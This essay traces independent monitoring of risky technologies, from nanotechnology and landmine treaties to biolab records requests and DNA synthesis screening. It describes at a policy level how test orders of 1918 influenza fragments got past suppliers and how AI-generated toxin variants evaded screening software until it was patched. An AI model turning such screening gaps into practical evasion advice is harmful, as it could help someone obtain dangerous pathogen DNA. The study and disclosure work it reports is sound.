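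Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, proposed creating a "governance coordinating committee" for each emerging technology, without the need for a treaty. Its staff would follow technical developments and track what regulators, companies and campaigners were doing. They would bring these groups together, point out gaps and overlaps, and warn of problems that nobody was handling. The committee would have no power to make rules or punish anyone, so it could start small and without new legislation.

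Such a committee is weak because it can only persuade. If it reports a gap that no agency is willing to fill, the gap remains. The committee was also a poor fit for molecular manufacturing, where there was hardly any activity to coordinate. Marchant and Wallach had more active fields in mind, such as synthetic biology and robotics.

### Why no dedicated monitor took hold

The main reason was that few scientists expected the technology soon, and many doubted that it would ever work. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*, but he noted that many vital components were "black boxes" whose workings nobody had designed. He thought advocates underestimated the strong forces between surfaces and the constant random jostling of molecules at that scale. When Jones wrote, around 2004, the Center for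 Responsible Nanotechnology had called a working fabricator plausible within a decade, but none was built in that time.

Official reviews did not settle whether such machines were feasible. According to Open Philanthropy, Britain's Royal Society saw no evidence in the scientific literature that they were possible. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations but did not think they could reliably predict what future systems would do. Open Philanthropy suggested that policy research might be better left until scientists agreed on feasibility. Although this was a reasonable position for a funder, it was discouraging for anyone hoping to set up a monitor.

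A monitor would also have struggled to decide what counted as a warning. In 1990 IBM researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. That was a step towards assembling matter atom by atom, but many laboratories use such microscopes for ordinary research, so treating equipment purchases as warnings would have produced frequent false alarms.

Published results were a better guide. The five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed, who included both sceptics and advocates, thought that a sudden dangerous advance was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless it came from a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a few well-informed readers of journals could have done most of the monitoring. A dedicated organisation would have been most useful for finding a secret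 project, but that was the task it was least equipped to do.

Attention meanwhile moved to nanoparticles, which companies were already putting in sunscreens and coatings. Toxicologists could test whether the particles harmed cells or lungs, and regulators for chemicals and workplaces already existed. Academics studied the ethics and law of nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy learned that little of their work concerned molecular manufacturing. When RIVM (2018), the Dutch public-health institute, proposed a way to monitor future nanotechnology, it focused on new nanomaterials. Monitoring products that people were inhaling or rubbing on their skin was surely the better use of public money at the time.

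The proposers had little money of their own. The Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was $814,135, about a third of what NRDC had expected its seismic project to cost in the first year, before allowing for inflation. The related Institute for Molecular Manufacturing took in $2,194. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its nanotechnology programme for 2015, but none of it was for a focused effort to develop molecular manufacturing. The proposers could hardly have bought access to laboratories, and there were no obvious ones to enter.

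### Needless alarm or useful rehearsal

There is a fairly strong case that this alarm was needless. In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not come. Open Philanthropy judged in 2015 that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. A treaty like Howard's ban would have stopped useful chemistry and medicine to prevent something nobody knew how to build. The proposals people actually tried were mostly workshops and voluntary guidelines, so acting early did little harm.

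On a more favourable reading, the proposers worked on problems that other technologies later made real. A DNA synthesiser is a small programmable machine that makes molecules to order, and is closer to Drexler's factory than almost anything else on sale. Wilson took up a suggestion by the Harvard biologist George Church to license these machines, fit them with electronic locators and program them not to make dangerous sequences. This is much the same idea as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's locked factories, though Church may well have reached it independently. It is hard to show that any of the nanotechnology plans directly influenced later monitors. The proposers also never had to negotiate with a company that wanted to keep its secrets.

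Wilson's decision to cover several technologies has proved sounder than the plans to cover nanotechnology alone. He classed both nanotechnology and AI as future sources of catastrophic risk, and had no reliable way of knowing which would come first. A body set up in 2013 to watch only molecular manufacturing would have had almost nothing to report for the next decade, while one with his broader scope would already have had people assigned to AI.

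## 1997–2014: citizens' groups check treaties and laboratories

Would-be monitors of molecular manufacturing had nothing to inspect, whereas tens of millions of landmines lay in the ground or in army depots when 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them. It has no inspectorate. Members report every year on their stockpiles and minefields, and they may send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator but never have.

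### Landmine Monitor

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the treaty, set up Landmine Monitor in 1998 to fill this gap. It recruited campaigners, academics and journalists, usually to report on their own countries. By 2001 more than 100 researchers were working in about 95 countries. They compared each government's treaty report with its laws, its answers to their questions, press reports, casualty records and the experience of people who clear mines. Editors checked the drafts and published them as an annual report in time for the treaty members' yearly meeting, so delegates arrived knowing the findings on their countries. The first report, in 1999, ran to more than 1,000 pages and also covered states that had not joined the treaty.

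The campaign had unusually good standing with governments. The treaty's preamble mentions it by name, and the campaign attends members' meetings as an observer. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2011* (2011) calls Landmine Monitor the treaty's de facto monitoring regime. That description comes from an admirer, but no official body has a competing claim to the role.

Mines suit this method because they have no peaceful use. The treaty lets members keep a few for training, but having any other anti-personnel mine is a violation, whatever the owner intends. Mines also stay where soldiers put them, often for decades, and hospitals treat the people they injure. A local researcher with no laboratory training can collect most of the evidence. Dangerous bacteria have lawful uses, so finding them is weak evidence of a violation.

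Even so, such a network is better at finding mines in use than mines in storage. Yemen declared in 2002 that it had destroyed its stockpile. In 2011, during an uprising, government forces laid thousands of mines at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital. Outsiders did not discover the hidden mines until they began to injure people. Journalists and Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind Landmine Monitor, publicised the casualties in 2013, and Yemen's government admitted a violation that November.

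Publicity also does little to restrain a government that would rather leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

### Carrying the model over to biology

The BioWeapons Prevention Project was founded in response to the 2001 collapse of talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. Its first yearbook (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2004) gives the launch date as 11 November 2002, but its later publications and website give 2003. The founders, groups that had followed the talks for years, wanted an annual publication and a worldwide network to contribute to it. Five governments, with help from foundations, paid for much of the first two years, and Finland paid for the yearbook.

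The BioWeapons Prevention Project took some time to develop anything like Landmine Monitor. From 2006 to 2008 it ran a European Union programme that, among other things, encouraged more states to join the convention, according to its *Building a Global Ban* (2009). The name "BioWeapons Monitor" first referred to a searchable online database, which IDSA's *Kaleidoscope* (2009) lists among the project's main publications. In 2008 four member groups, from South Africa, Germany, India and Britain, decided to monitor states directly, and they published their first country reports in December 2010.

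Researchers asked much the same questions of each country: what biodefence work it did, how many high-containment laboratories it had and what they studied, whether anyone was working on smallpox, and which factories made vaccines. They looked for outbreaks of rare diseases such as anthrax and plague. They also recorded the country's laws, its training for scientists, its part in treaty meetings and any past accusations against it.

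The annual declarations that treaty members are supposed to exchange were the natural place to start, but most were missing or private. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2013* (2013), 57 of 170 members had filed one by late October that year, and only 21 had made theirs public. Brazil and Kenya had filed declarations in 2010 but did not provide copies when the project's researchers asked for them.

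Researchers therefore had to find other sources, and the best ones varied by country. As the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2010* (2010) explains, much of the information on Germany and Brazil was online, though most of the Brazilian material was only in Portuguese. In India and Kenya, interviews with officials, scientists and companies were often more useful. Kenyan agencies provided much of the information for the Kenyan chapter, although they withheld the declaration. Information on biodefence was especially scarce in Brazil and India.

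To guard against mistakes, the editors generally wanted two different sources for anything controversial, and they let governments respond before publication. Using two sources helps only if the second does more than repeat the first.

| Edition | Countries covered | Share of treaty members | Governments that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4 | 2% | Germany, Norway |
| 2011 | 8 | 5% | Norway, Switzerland |
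| 2012 | 8 | 5% | Norway |
| 2013 | 8 | 5% | Norway, Switzerland |
| 2014 | 19 | 11% | Norway, Switzerland |

The editors preferred countries with advanced biotechnology, so these percentages understate how much of the relevant activity they covered. But coverage was erratic. Only Germany and India appeared in all five editions, and the United States and Britain dropped out in 2013. Switzerland joined in 2011 because its foreign ministry suggested it, which was welcome, but countries that volunteer for monitoring are probably not the ones that most need it.

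### What a clean report was worth

None of the editions reported evidence that a country it covered was currently breaking the treaty. In 2011 the editors wrote that they had found no such evidence "in the public domain". The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2014* (2014) omitted those words from the corresponding sentence, even though it was the first edition to cover Russia. Ten years earlier, the project's yearbook had described considerable doubts about whether Russia had ended all its banned work and noted that key sites were closed to foreign researchers.

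A clean report means little when open sources would probably miss a violation. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, and that researchers would find evidence of a real one only 10% of the time. After they report finding nothing, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

Readers have hardly any reason to change their minds. But if the researchers would find a real violation 70% of the time, as might be true of freshly laid mines, the same lack of findings would lower the chance of a violation to about 7%.

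The 2014 edition was also less independent than the first. In 2010 the project deliberately used researchers in the countries they covered. Four years later, one author in Virginia wrote the chapters on Australia, China, South Korea and the United States, and an author in New Delhi covered Pakistan. An employee of the Czech State Office for Nuclear Safety, a government agency, wrote the Czech chapter, which may have been accurate but was not independent of the state it covered.

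The BioWeapons Prevention Project had also softened its language. In 2010 it described the monitor as an effort to "hold governments accountable". In its *BioWeapons Monitor 2012* (2012), published after the work had moved to the University of Bradford, the aim was to "complement and work with governments". The 2014 editors no longer mentioned the two-source rule. These changes could have innocent explanations. Researchers needed officials to answer their questions, so they had good reason to be polite, and the convention's members had just agreed on a new programme of meetings that the project hoped to assist.

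The 2014 edition appears to have been the last. The publication was always fragile because it depended on one or two governments for each year's money, and more than doubling the number of countries probably raised its costs. The project had also lost its base at a Geneva research centre, which hosted it until 2009, according to the Graduate Institute's *BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP)*. The project's *Daily Reports from BWC Meetings*, a smaller activity, have lasted much longer. Richard Guthrie has written them since 2006, and they require one knowledgeable person in Geneva instead of a researcher in every country.

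### The Sunshine Project and its records requests

The Sunshine Project, a small group with an office in Austin, Texas, focused on the United States, where it had a legal right to demand documents. NIH's rules for recombinant DNA research, which grew out of the Asilomar conference, require institutions to release their biosafety committees' minutes to the public on request. Many states also have public-records laws that apply to their universities. In 2004 the group's American director, Edward Hammond, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. He found that some rarely met and others had little or nothing to hand over.

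Hammond's best-known case began in February 2006, when a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while cleaning equipment for experiments with airborne bacteria. That April a hospital told the university that three people from another of its laboratories had tested positive for Q fever, according to The Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*. Both diseases cause fever and can be hard to cure. The bacteria that cause them were on the government's list of "select agents", which laboratories may handle only under federal supervision. Scoop explained that a university had to report an infection at once and file a form within seven days. Texas A&M reported neither case.

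Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency in charge, did not discover the exposures themselves. They visited in 2006 while one of the exposed workers was at home sick, and nobody told them why. Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny* notes that they found many other faults at the laboratory over three years, including poorly guarded pathogens and people with unauthorised access. The CDC had the right to enter laboratories, but it was inspecting about 350 of them and relied on them to report their own accidents.

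The Sunshine Project requested Texas A&M's records under Texas law and received e-mails about the *Brucella* case on 10 April 2007. The university told the CDC about the infection that month, a year late. On 25 June the group obtained the documents on Q fever, and it published its findings the next day. The Dallas Morning News (2007) reported that federal officials were by then investigating both cases.

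On 30 June the CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents. The agency had never issued such a broad suspension, a spokesman said in CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. Two months later the CDC published a critical report and kept the suspension in force until the university corrected the problems, according to CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. Ramshaw's *Texas A&M failed to report safety problems in lab, documents show* draws on the records to show that at least one exposed worker had lacked federal approval to handle the bacteria. Other experiments had taken place in a laboratory not authorised for them.

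In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty under the select-agent rules. NIH had been giving it roughly $300,000 a year for *Brucella* research alone, so the months of lost work probably hurt at least as much as the fine. The Sunshine Project suspended its operations the same month for lack of money.

### Why the requests worked

The group succeeded because most of the legal powers it needed already existed. Federal law made the university's silence an offence, state law entitled outsiders to the documents, and the CDC could close the laboratory. Hammond supplied persistence and publicity. Without the CDC's powers, the Texas documents might have led to little more than a week of embarrassing news coverage. By contrast, when a University of California laboratory used an uncertified plasmid in 1977, outsiders had heard only rumours, and the university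 investigated itself.

Requests for records work only if somebody has written the facts down. The Sunshine Project's *Texas A&M Conceals Another Biowarfare Accident* criticizes the biosafety committee's minutes for omitting the Q fever cases, which were mentioned only in a few e-mails. If university staff had discussed the cases by telephone instead, there would have been no e-mails to request. Successful requests may lead institutions to write less down, though a law that requires written accident reports limits how much they can leave out.

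The case seems to have made other laboratories more candid. Reports to the CDC of losses and possible releases of select agents rose steeply over the next few years. Clearer instructions from the agency probably account for part of the increase, but a million-dollar penalty for failing to report must have contributed too.

Laboratory directors thought critics exaggerated the danger. Stanley Lemon, who ran the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas, told the Sun Journal that laboratories take accidents very seriously and that the person most at risk is the worker, typically from a needle. The EDU Ledger's *Federal Agencies Investigate Bioweapons Exposure at Texas A&M* supported him in this case, reporting little danger of an outbreak because neither disease spreads easily between people. Hammond replied that Texas A&M was probably not the only university with such problems, and that much of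 this research was improvised and sometimes unsafe.

Hammond also called the infections a "biowarfare accident", which was unfair to a university doing defensive research. But he relied on the university's own documents, which journalists and the CDC could check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* later used the affair to teach scientists why the public distrusts them. It attributes much of that distrust to the failure to report, which is surely right, because the year of silence, unlike the infections, was a decision.

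Officials' more serious objection was that records about dangerous pathogens could help a thief or a terrorist. The CDC would not say which agents its suspension covered, and a 2002 law shields much of what federal agencies know about select-agent laboratories. AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) shows how much can be disclosed safely. It names the bacterium, the month of the exposure and the professor in charge, none of which would help anyone steal a culture, whereas a freezer inventory or a floor plan could.

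### Counting the most dangerous laboratories

Outsiders can also make laboratories visible by listing them. Laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the successor to the P4 grade of 1976, handle the deadliest pathogens, such as Ebola virus. Outsiders can find most of these laboratories because they are expensive, need special ventilation and waste treatment, and are usually announced in a press release.

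Operational BSL-4 laboratories are still hard to count. The 2014 BioWeapons Monitor reported 34 in 12 countries but listed 35, including a Chinese laboratory that was reportedly not yet running and two Japanese laboratories that were operating at BSL-3. Excluding those three leaves 32 in ten countries.

In 2021, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University launched Global BioLabs, which extended the counting worldwide. It maps BSL-4 laboratories from public sources and compares national rules on safety, security and dual-use research. That year it listed 59 laboratories in 23 countries, including planned ones. Its 2023 report listed 69 in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. It also found 57 "BSL-3 plus" laboratories, which add precautions to those of the second-highest biosafety level. Most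 of the BSL-4 laboratories were in cities, where an escaped pathogen could expose more people.

The map shows neighbours, journalists and diplomats which laboratories exist and whether the host country regulates them, but it leaves out most of the places where an accident or a weapons programme could begin. In 2011 the BioWeapons Prevention Project counted fewer than 20 BSL-4 laboratories in eight countries but more than 2,000 BSL-3 laboratories, two-thirds of them in the United States.

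A map also cannot show what people do inside a laboratory. Outsiders knew for years that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was building a BSL-4 laboratory. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in the same city, this knowledge did not settle whether the virus had come from the institute. Scientists there had done much of their coronavirus research at lower levels of containment.

### Secret sites, false accusations and short grants

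Open sources are weakest against a government determined to hide something. The Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons programme inside civilian companies for years. Few countries have a records law that would require a ministry to answer an outsider's request. Even in the United States, such laws usually exempt defence secrets, and state laws written for public bodies do not require private universities or companies to respond. The Sunshine Project could expose Texas A&M partly because Texas A&M was a state university.

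The groups could also hurt innocent people by getting something wrong, and false alarms are common where violations are rare. In 2011 an unusual strain of *E. coli* killed about 50 people, most of them in Germany, and some commentators suspected bioterrorism. Health officials in Hamburg wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers, and growers lost a great deal of money within days. The source turned out to be fenugreek sprouts. A volunteer working from newspaper reports, without the officials' laboratories and legal powers, could easily have made the same mistake and would have had less chance of correcting it.

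A government may also use public information in bad faith. Issues in Science and Technology's *Preparing for Twenty-First-Century Bioweapons* describes Russia's claims about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine as disinformation, and argues that independent groups can help to rebut such claims. Their rebuttals probably help with undecided readers, but the essay concedes that facts alone do not entirely counter a disinformation campaign. An accuser can take real names and addresses from a published list of laboratories and put them in a false story, but everyone else can use the same list to check whether a laboratory was ever secret. On balance, that seems a good reason to keep publishing.

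Funding has been the most persistent problem. The Sunshine Project closed after its greatest success, and the BioWeapons Monitor stopped after its widest survey. Neither had anything to sell, so they relied on governments and foundations, which could lose interest without giving a reason. Journalists have sometimes done similar work. In 2015, for example, USA Today used records requests to investigate accidents at laboratories across the United States. But newspapers usually move on to another subject after publishing a story.

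By 2019 far more groups were attending the convention's meetings, and they were better funded. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, welcomed the growth but noted that most of the representatives were still white and Western, and that many now had the same funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in biological risks that could cause a global catastrophe. That is a reasonable priority for a grant-maker, but it might not have led to funding for work such as reading the minutes of a university safety committee in Texas.

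## 2004–2026: DNA suppliers screen their own customers

The Sunshine Project had to use public-records laws to find out what biologists were doing, but companies that make DNA to order learn this through their ordinary business, usually before the experiment starts. A customer sends a sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Since about 2004, biologists, companies and officials have argued over whether suppliers should check orders and customers for signs of danger, a practice called synthesis screening, and whether anyone should force them to.

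### What an order reveals

In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from its published genome, without a natural sample. The synthetic DNA cost them $300,000 and would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds much of the work on screening, wrote the report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

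With research partners, they had compared more than 200 points where someone might interrupt an attempt to make a dangerous pathogen, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They judged synthetic DNA the most promising, partly because almost every way of engineering a pathogen requires it. An order for DNA also reveals far more about a customer's intentions than an order for petri dishes, and only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. Sentinel has a stake in this conclusion, but the reasons for it are good.

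A supplier usually starts by using software to compare the order with databases of genes from known pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing worrying and go ahead. If there is a match, someone with biological training should look at it, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The supplier also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution, does not appear on a sanctions list and has a plausible use for the DNA. It can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

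The supplier needs both checks because a dangerous sequence can have a good purpose. The CDC, for example, built a synthetic version of Ebola virus to test treatments faster.

Turning DNA into a weapon takes skill, and for now lack of skill probably stops more people than screening does. In a trial partly funded by Sentinel, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Access to the AI models of mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, though those who had it did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Sentinel's staff expect this to be the last such reassuring result.

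### The vote that Berkeley did not hold

In 2004, George Church, a Harvard biologist who wanted DNA synthesisers to be licensed, proposed that DNA suppliers check their orders. Private developers soon wrote screening software that companies could choose to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

In May 2006 synthetic biologists, who design DNA to give organisms new functions, held their second international conference at Berkeley, California. Stephen Maurer, who taught public policy at the university there, had worked with colleagues on proposals for the participants to vote on. Under these proposals, researchers would boycott suppliers that did not screen, and would accept a duty to investigate and report dangerous behaviour by colleagues. The boycott was a clever idea because scientists had no authority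 over the suppliers but could put pressure on them as customers.

Just before the meeting, more than thirty civil-society organisations, including the ETC Group and Greenpeace, published an open letter asking the scientists to withdraw the proposals. They objected that people in the field were writing its rules without consulting anyone else, much the same complaint that critics of Asilomar had made in 1975. They called for a public debate that would also cover health, the environment, human rights and the effects on poorer countries.

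The organisers did not hold the vote. They issued a declaration supporting better screening software and its use by all suppliers, and invited comments. The letter's influence on this decision is hard to judge, since some of the scientists had their own doubts about the plan. The critics did not get the broad public process they wanted, and the suppliers avoided a boycott. The critics were right that the voters would have had an interest in the outcome. But boycotting unscreened DNA would have caused the voters some inconvenience and protected everyone else, so it was an odd case in which to oppose self-governance.

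In June a reporter from *The Guardian* added to the case for screening by ordering a short piece of smallpox DNA and having it delivered to a London flat. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit, credits the episode with drawing considerable attention to the problem.

### Two industry codes in 2009

The International Association Synthetic Biology, a group of mostly German companies, started work on a code of conduct in 2008. Its members agreed that a human expert should examine any suspicious match. In the summer of 2009, two larger companies, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, suggested a cheaper method, in which software would compare each order with a fixed list of dangerous sequences. This kind of screening is fast and predictable, but it misses dangerous sequences that aren't on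 the list.

The association adopted its code in early November 2009. Later that month DNA2.0 and Geneart joined three other big suppliers to launch the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a rival code. By then DNA2.0 and Geneart had largely given up on relying on a list. Under the protocol described in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, members would compare every order in full with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one of the big public sequence collections. They would also check the proteins that the DNA could encode, establish each customer's identity and keep records. Competition between the codes therefore seems to have raised the standard. The consortium's code became the more important one because the consortium had the bigger companies.

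The US government published guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary. The consortium's members, now a few dozen companies, make roughly 80% of the world's synthetic DNA by the usual estimate. But a person with bad intentions needs only one supplier, which may be a small one that accounts for little of the world's output.

It is also unclear whether members do what they promise. In Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an executive at a member company calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system", because the companies agreed on how to behave and then simply asked one another to comply.

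### Why a supplier gains by screening less

Software for checking sequences is free or cheap. Checking customers costs more because somebody has to look up their employers and publications. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, at the same or better accuracy. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a human check on a customer who orders only once costs 7% to 20% of the price, which could be the supplier's whole profit. An AI-assisted check costs less than 2%.

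Screening is an expense, and a supplier that asks questions also delays the order and occasionally loses it to a competitor that doesn't ask. The benefit goes almost entirely to people who will never buy anything from the company. A careless supplier is also unlikely to face consequences, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and without good records investigators would have trouble tracing the DNA to its maker. Each company therefore does better by leaving the checks to others, even if all of them would prefer an industry in which everyone screened.

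This explains why many suppliers have asked to be regulated. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen, reproduced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that have paid for screening for years would also benefit commercially, since a law would make their rivals pay for it too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists capture of the regulator by the industry among the risks of the coming rules. The case for a law doesn't depend on the companies' motives, but those motives are a reason not to let the companies write it.

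### A private body for standards

To make screening cheaper, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the World Economic Forum convened specialists from industry, universities, governments and civil society to develop the Common Mechanism, a free tool that any supplier could use. NTI also wanted a permanent organisation for such work. Four authors, three from its biology programme, proposed the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which would look at risks at every stage of research. It would help funders to set biosecurity standards, advise universities and companies on oversight, work with publishers on papers that someone might misuse, and suggest incentives or laws to governments.

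IBBIS began work in February 2024 as an independent organisation based in Geneva, according to NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience*. An international steering group convened by NTI guided its design. IBBIS is now a Swiss foundation, so its own board runs it, and a public supervisor checks that it spends its money on its stated purpose. Governments and DNA suppliers have no vote on its decisions, unlike the members of a treaty body or trade association.

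Philanthropists paid IBBIS's first operating costs. Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, reports a $3 million launch grant from the charity Founders Pledge and a staff of about ten. Money for individual projects seems less secure. On Manifund, a site where donors pick projects to support, an appeal sought between $206,000 and $420,500 for another year's work on the Common Mechanism, a small budget for software that IBBIS hopes suppliers worldwide will rely on.

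IBBIS released the Common Mechanism as open-source software in May 2024, so suppliers can run it on their own computers without sending confidential orders to anyone. The International Organization for Standardization had published a standard for DNA suppliers, ISO 20688-2, that March, but it leaves much to the supplier's judgement. IBBIS and EBRC are developing a minimum standard for customer checks that governments could adopt. A separate industry-backed group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, because no government has specified in enough detail which ones suppliers should flag.

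IBBIS also maps the industry, and has counted more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide synthetic DNA or RNA, according to Longterm Wiki. The count is far higher than Sentinel's 200 because it includes resellers and makers of benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. IBBIS judged that over 500 of the companies would have to screen their orders to be sure of obeying local rules, such as export controls and pathogen licences. Without screening, a company might not know that it had made a pathogen's gene and needed a licence to export it.

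No treaty or statute gives IBBIS the right to enter a supplier's premises, read its order book or punish it, so it cannot inspect those companies to find out whether they screen. It is a private body that monitors the industry only in outline, and most of its influence comes from making compliance easy. That is probably a sensible use of ten people, but it does nothing about a supplier that has a free tool available and still chooses not to screen.

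### Thirty-six of thirty-eight

Outsiders can test a supplier without its permission by ordering from it. In October 2023 a team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this with the FBI's approval. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the team had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and gave a false affiliation. Thirty-six of the suppliers shipped their orders, which together contained enough DNA to make the virus three times over.

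The exact count comes from Esvelt's testimony. The team's report, as quoted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, said more generally that "nearly all" the screening practices in use that month had failed.

Suppliers had some reasonable excuses. A fragment of a virus is generally harmless by itself, no American law required them to refuse it, and none of them could see what the others were selling. These excuses explain the failure to recognise the sequence better than the failure to check the customer. The buyer's affiliation was false, and 36 companies either did not check it or were satisfied by what they found. The team tested one kind of order in one month, before the US government had tied any conditions to its research grants. Esvelt was not a neutral party, because he had helped to found SecureDNA, a non-profit that offers its own screening software.

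Some specialists still disputed the method. IFP describes the methodology of a 2025 study with a similar finding as "hotly debated", but adds that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. Sentinel funded one of these. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* outlines a plan to consult suppliers and law-enforcement agencies, then approach suppliers in 2024 and 2025 as different kinds of customers ordering sequences of varying risk. This design was better than placing a single kind of order because it could show which part of the process went wrong. Sentinel's staff say that publishing the results would expose particular weaknesses and show criminals which suppliers to use. They may well be right, but withholding the results leaves the public relying on a summary from the study's funder.

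### Microsoft's test and its secret data

In 2023 Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann looked for a weakness in suppliers' screening software while preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design. They used AI to generate new versions of a known toxin's sequence, and nearly all of them passed the checks of four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their draft.

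They waited two years to publish. In that time they brought in suppliers and the makers of screening software, much as security researchers warn a developer about a flaw before announcing it. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The team had generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and the existing tools did not catch them reliably. The software makers then wrote and installed patches. In a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the variants judged most dangerous, GlobalSpec reported.

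The test was done entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so the study could not establish how many variants would have worked. In later laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins that researchers had redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function. This is why Sentinel's staff don't regard AI-designed sequences as the most urgent problem. The 97% figure also applies only to one set of variants and the AI tools of about 2023. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said a harder task for the future will be predicting the danger of proteins that do not yet exist.

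The industry did rather better in this test than in Esvelt's. Competing companies fixed a shared problem before the public heard of it. They could do so because Microsoft's team worked with them from an early stage and several of their employees became co-authors. Esvelt's team had approached the suppliers as unknown customers would, and so learned how the suppliers treated such customers. Microsoft's team learned what was wrong with the software and was able to get it fixed, but having company employees as co-authors made its evaluation less independent.

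Other scientists needed the paper's data to check or extend the work, but the same files were an information hazard because they might help somebody evade screening. *Science* normally expects authors to make their data available, but it accepted a compromise in which IBBIS keeps the sensitive material and releases it in tiers. Summaries that pose little risk are the easiest to obtain, while detailed data and working software have stricter conditions. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

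Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this service. The arrangement also allows material to be declassified once it is no longer dangerous, or transferred to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. The transfer provision is wise because many private monitors have run out of money.

Using a custodian is a clear improvement on the two older choices, which were to publish everything or to withhold it and ask for trust. But this custodian has ties to the study's authors, a weakness that is easy to fix. Tessa Alexanian, the second author, worked at IBBIS on the Common Mechanism, one of the tools whose performance such a study can test. A scientist who suspects that the success of the patches was overstated must therefore request the data from one author's former employer, which another author's employer endowed. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but it could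 protect itself by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses and why, and by letting someone else hear appeals.

### How many suppliers have to screen

It may seem that one careless supplier is enough to defeat the whole system. IFP argues that this is too pessimistic, because a buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen takes a risk with every order. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a share *c* of suppliers screen and that each of them catches a dangerous order with probability *e*. A buyer picks suppliers at random. After a catch, the buyer stops for good with probability *r*, because the police step in or the buyer loses heart, and otherwise tries again. The chance that the buyer eventually gets the DNA is

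P = (1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *r*))

If screeners catch 90% of dangerous orders and half of all catches end the attempt, a buyer succeeds 95% of the time when 10% of suppliers screen. The success rate is still 90% at 20% coverage, then falls to 71% at 50% and 44% at 80%. The first suppliers to adopt screening therefore achieve very little, and later ones achieve more. Sentinel commissioned a fuller model from the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande and found much the same pattern, with rapid gains once coverage passes 50 or 60%. Sentinel wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030.

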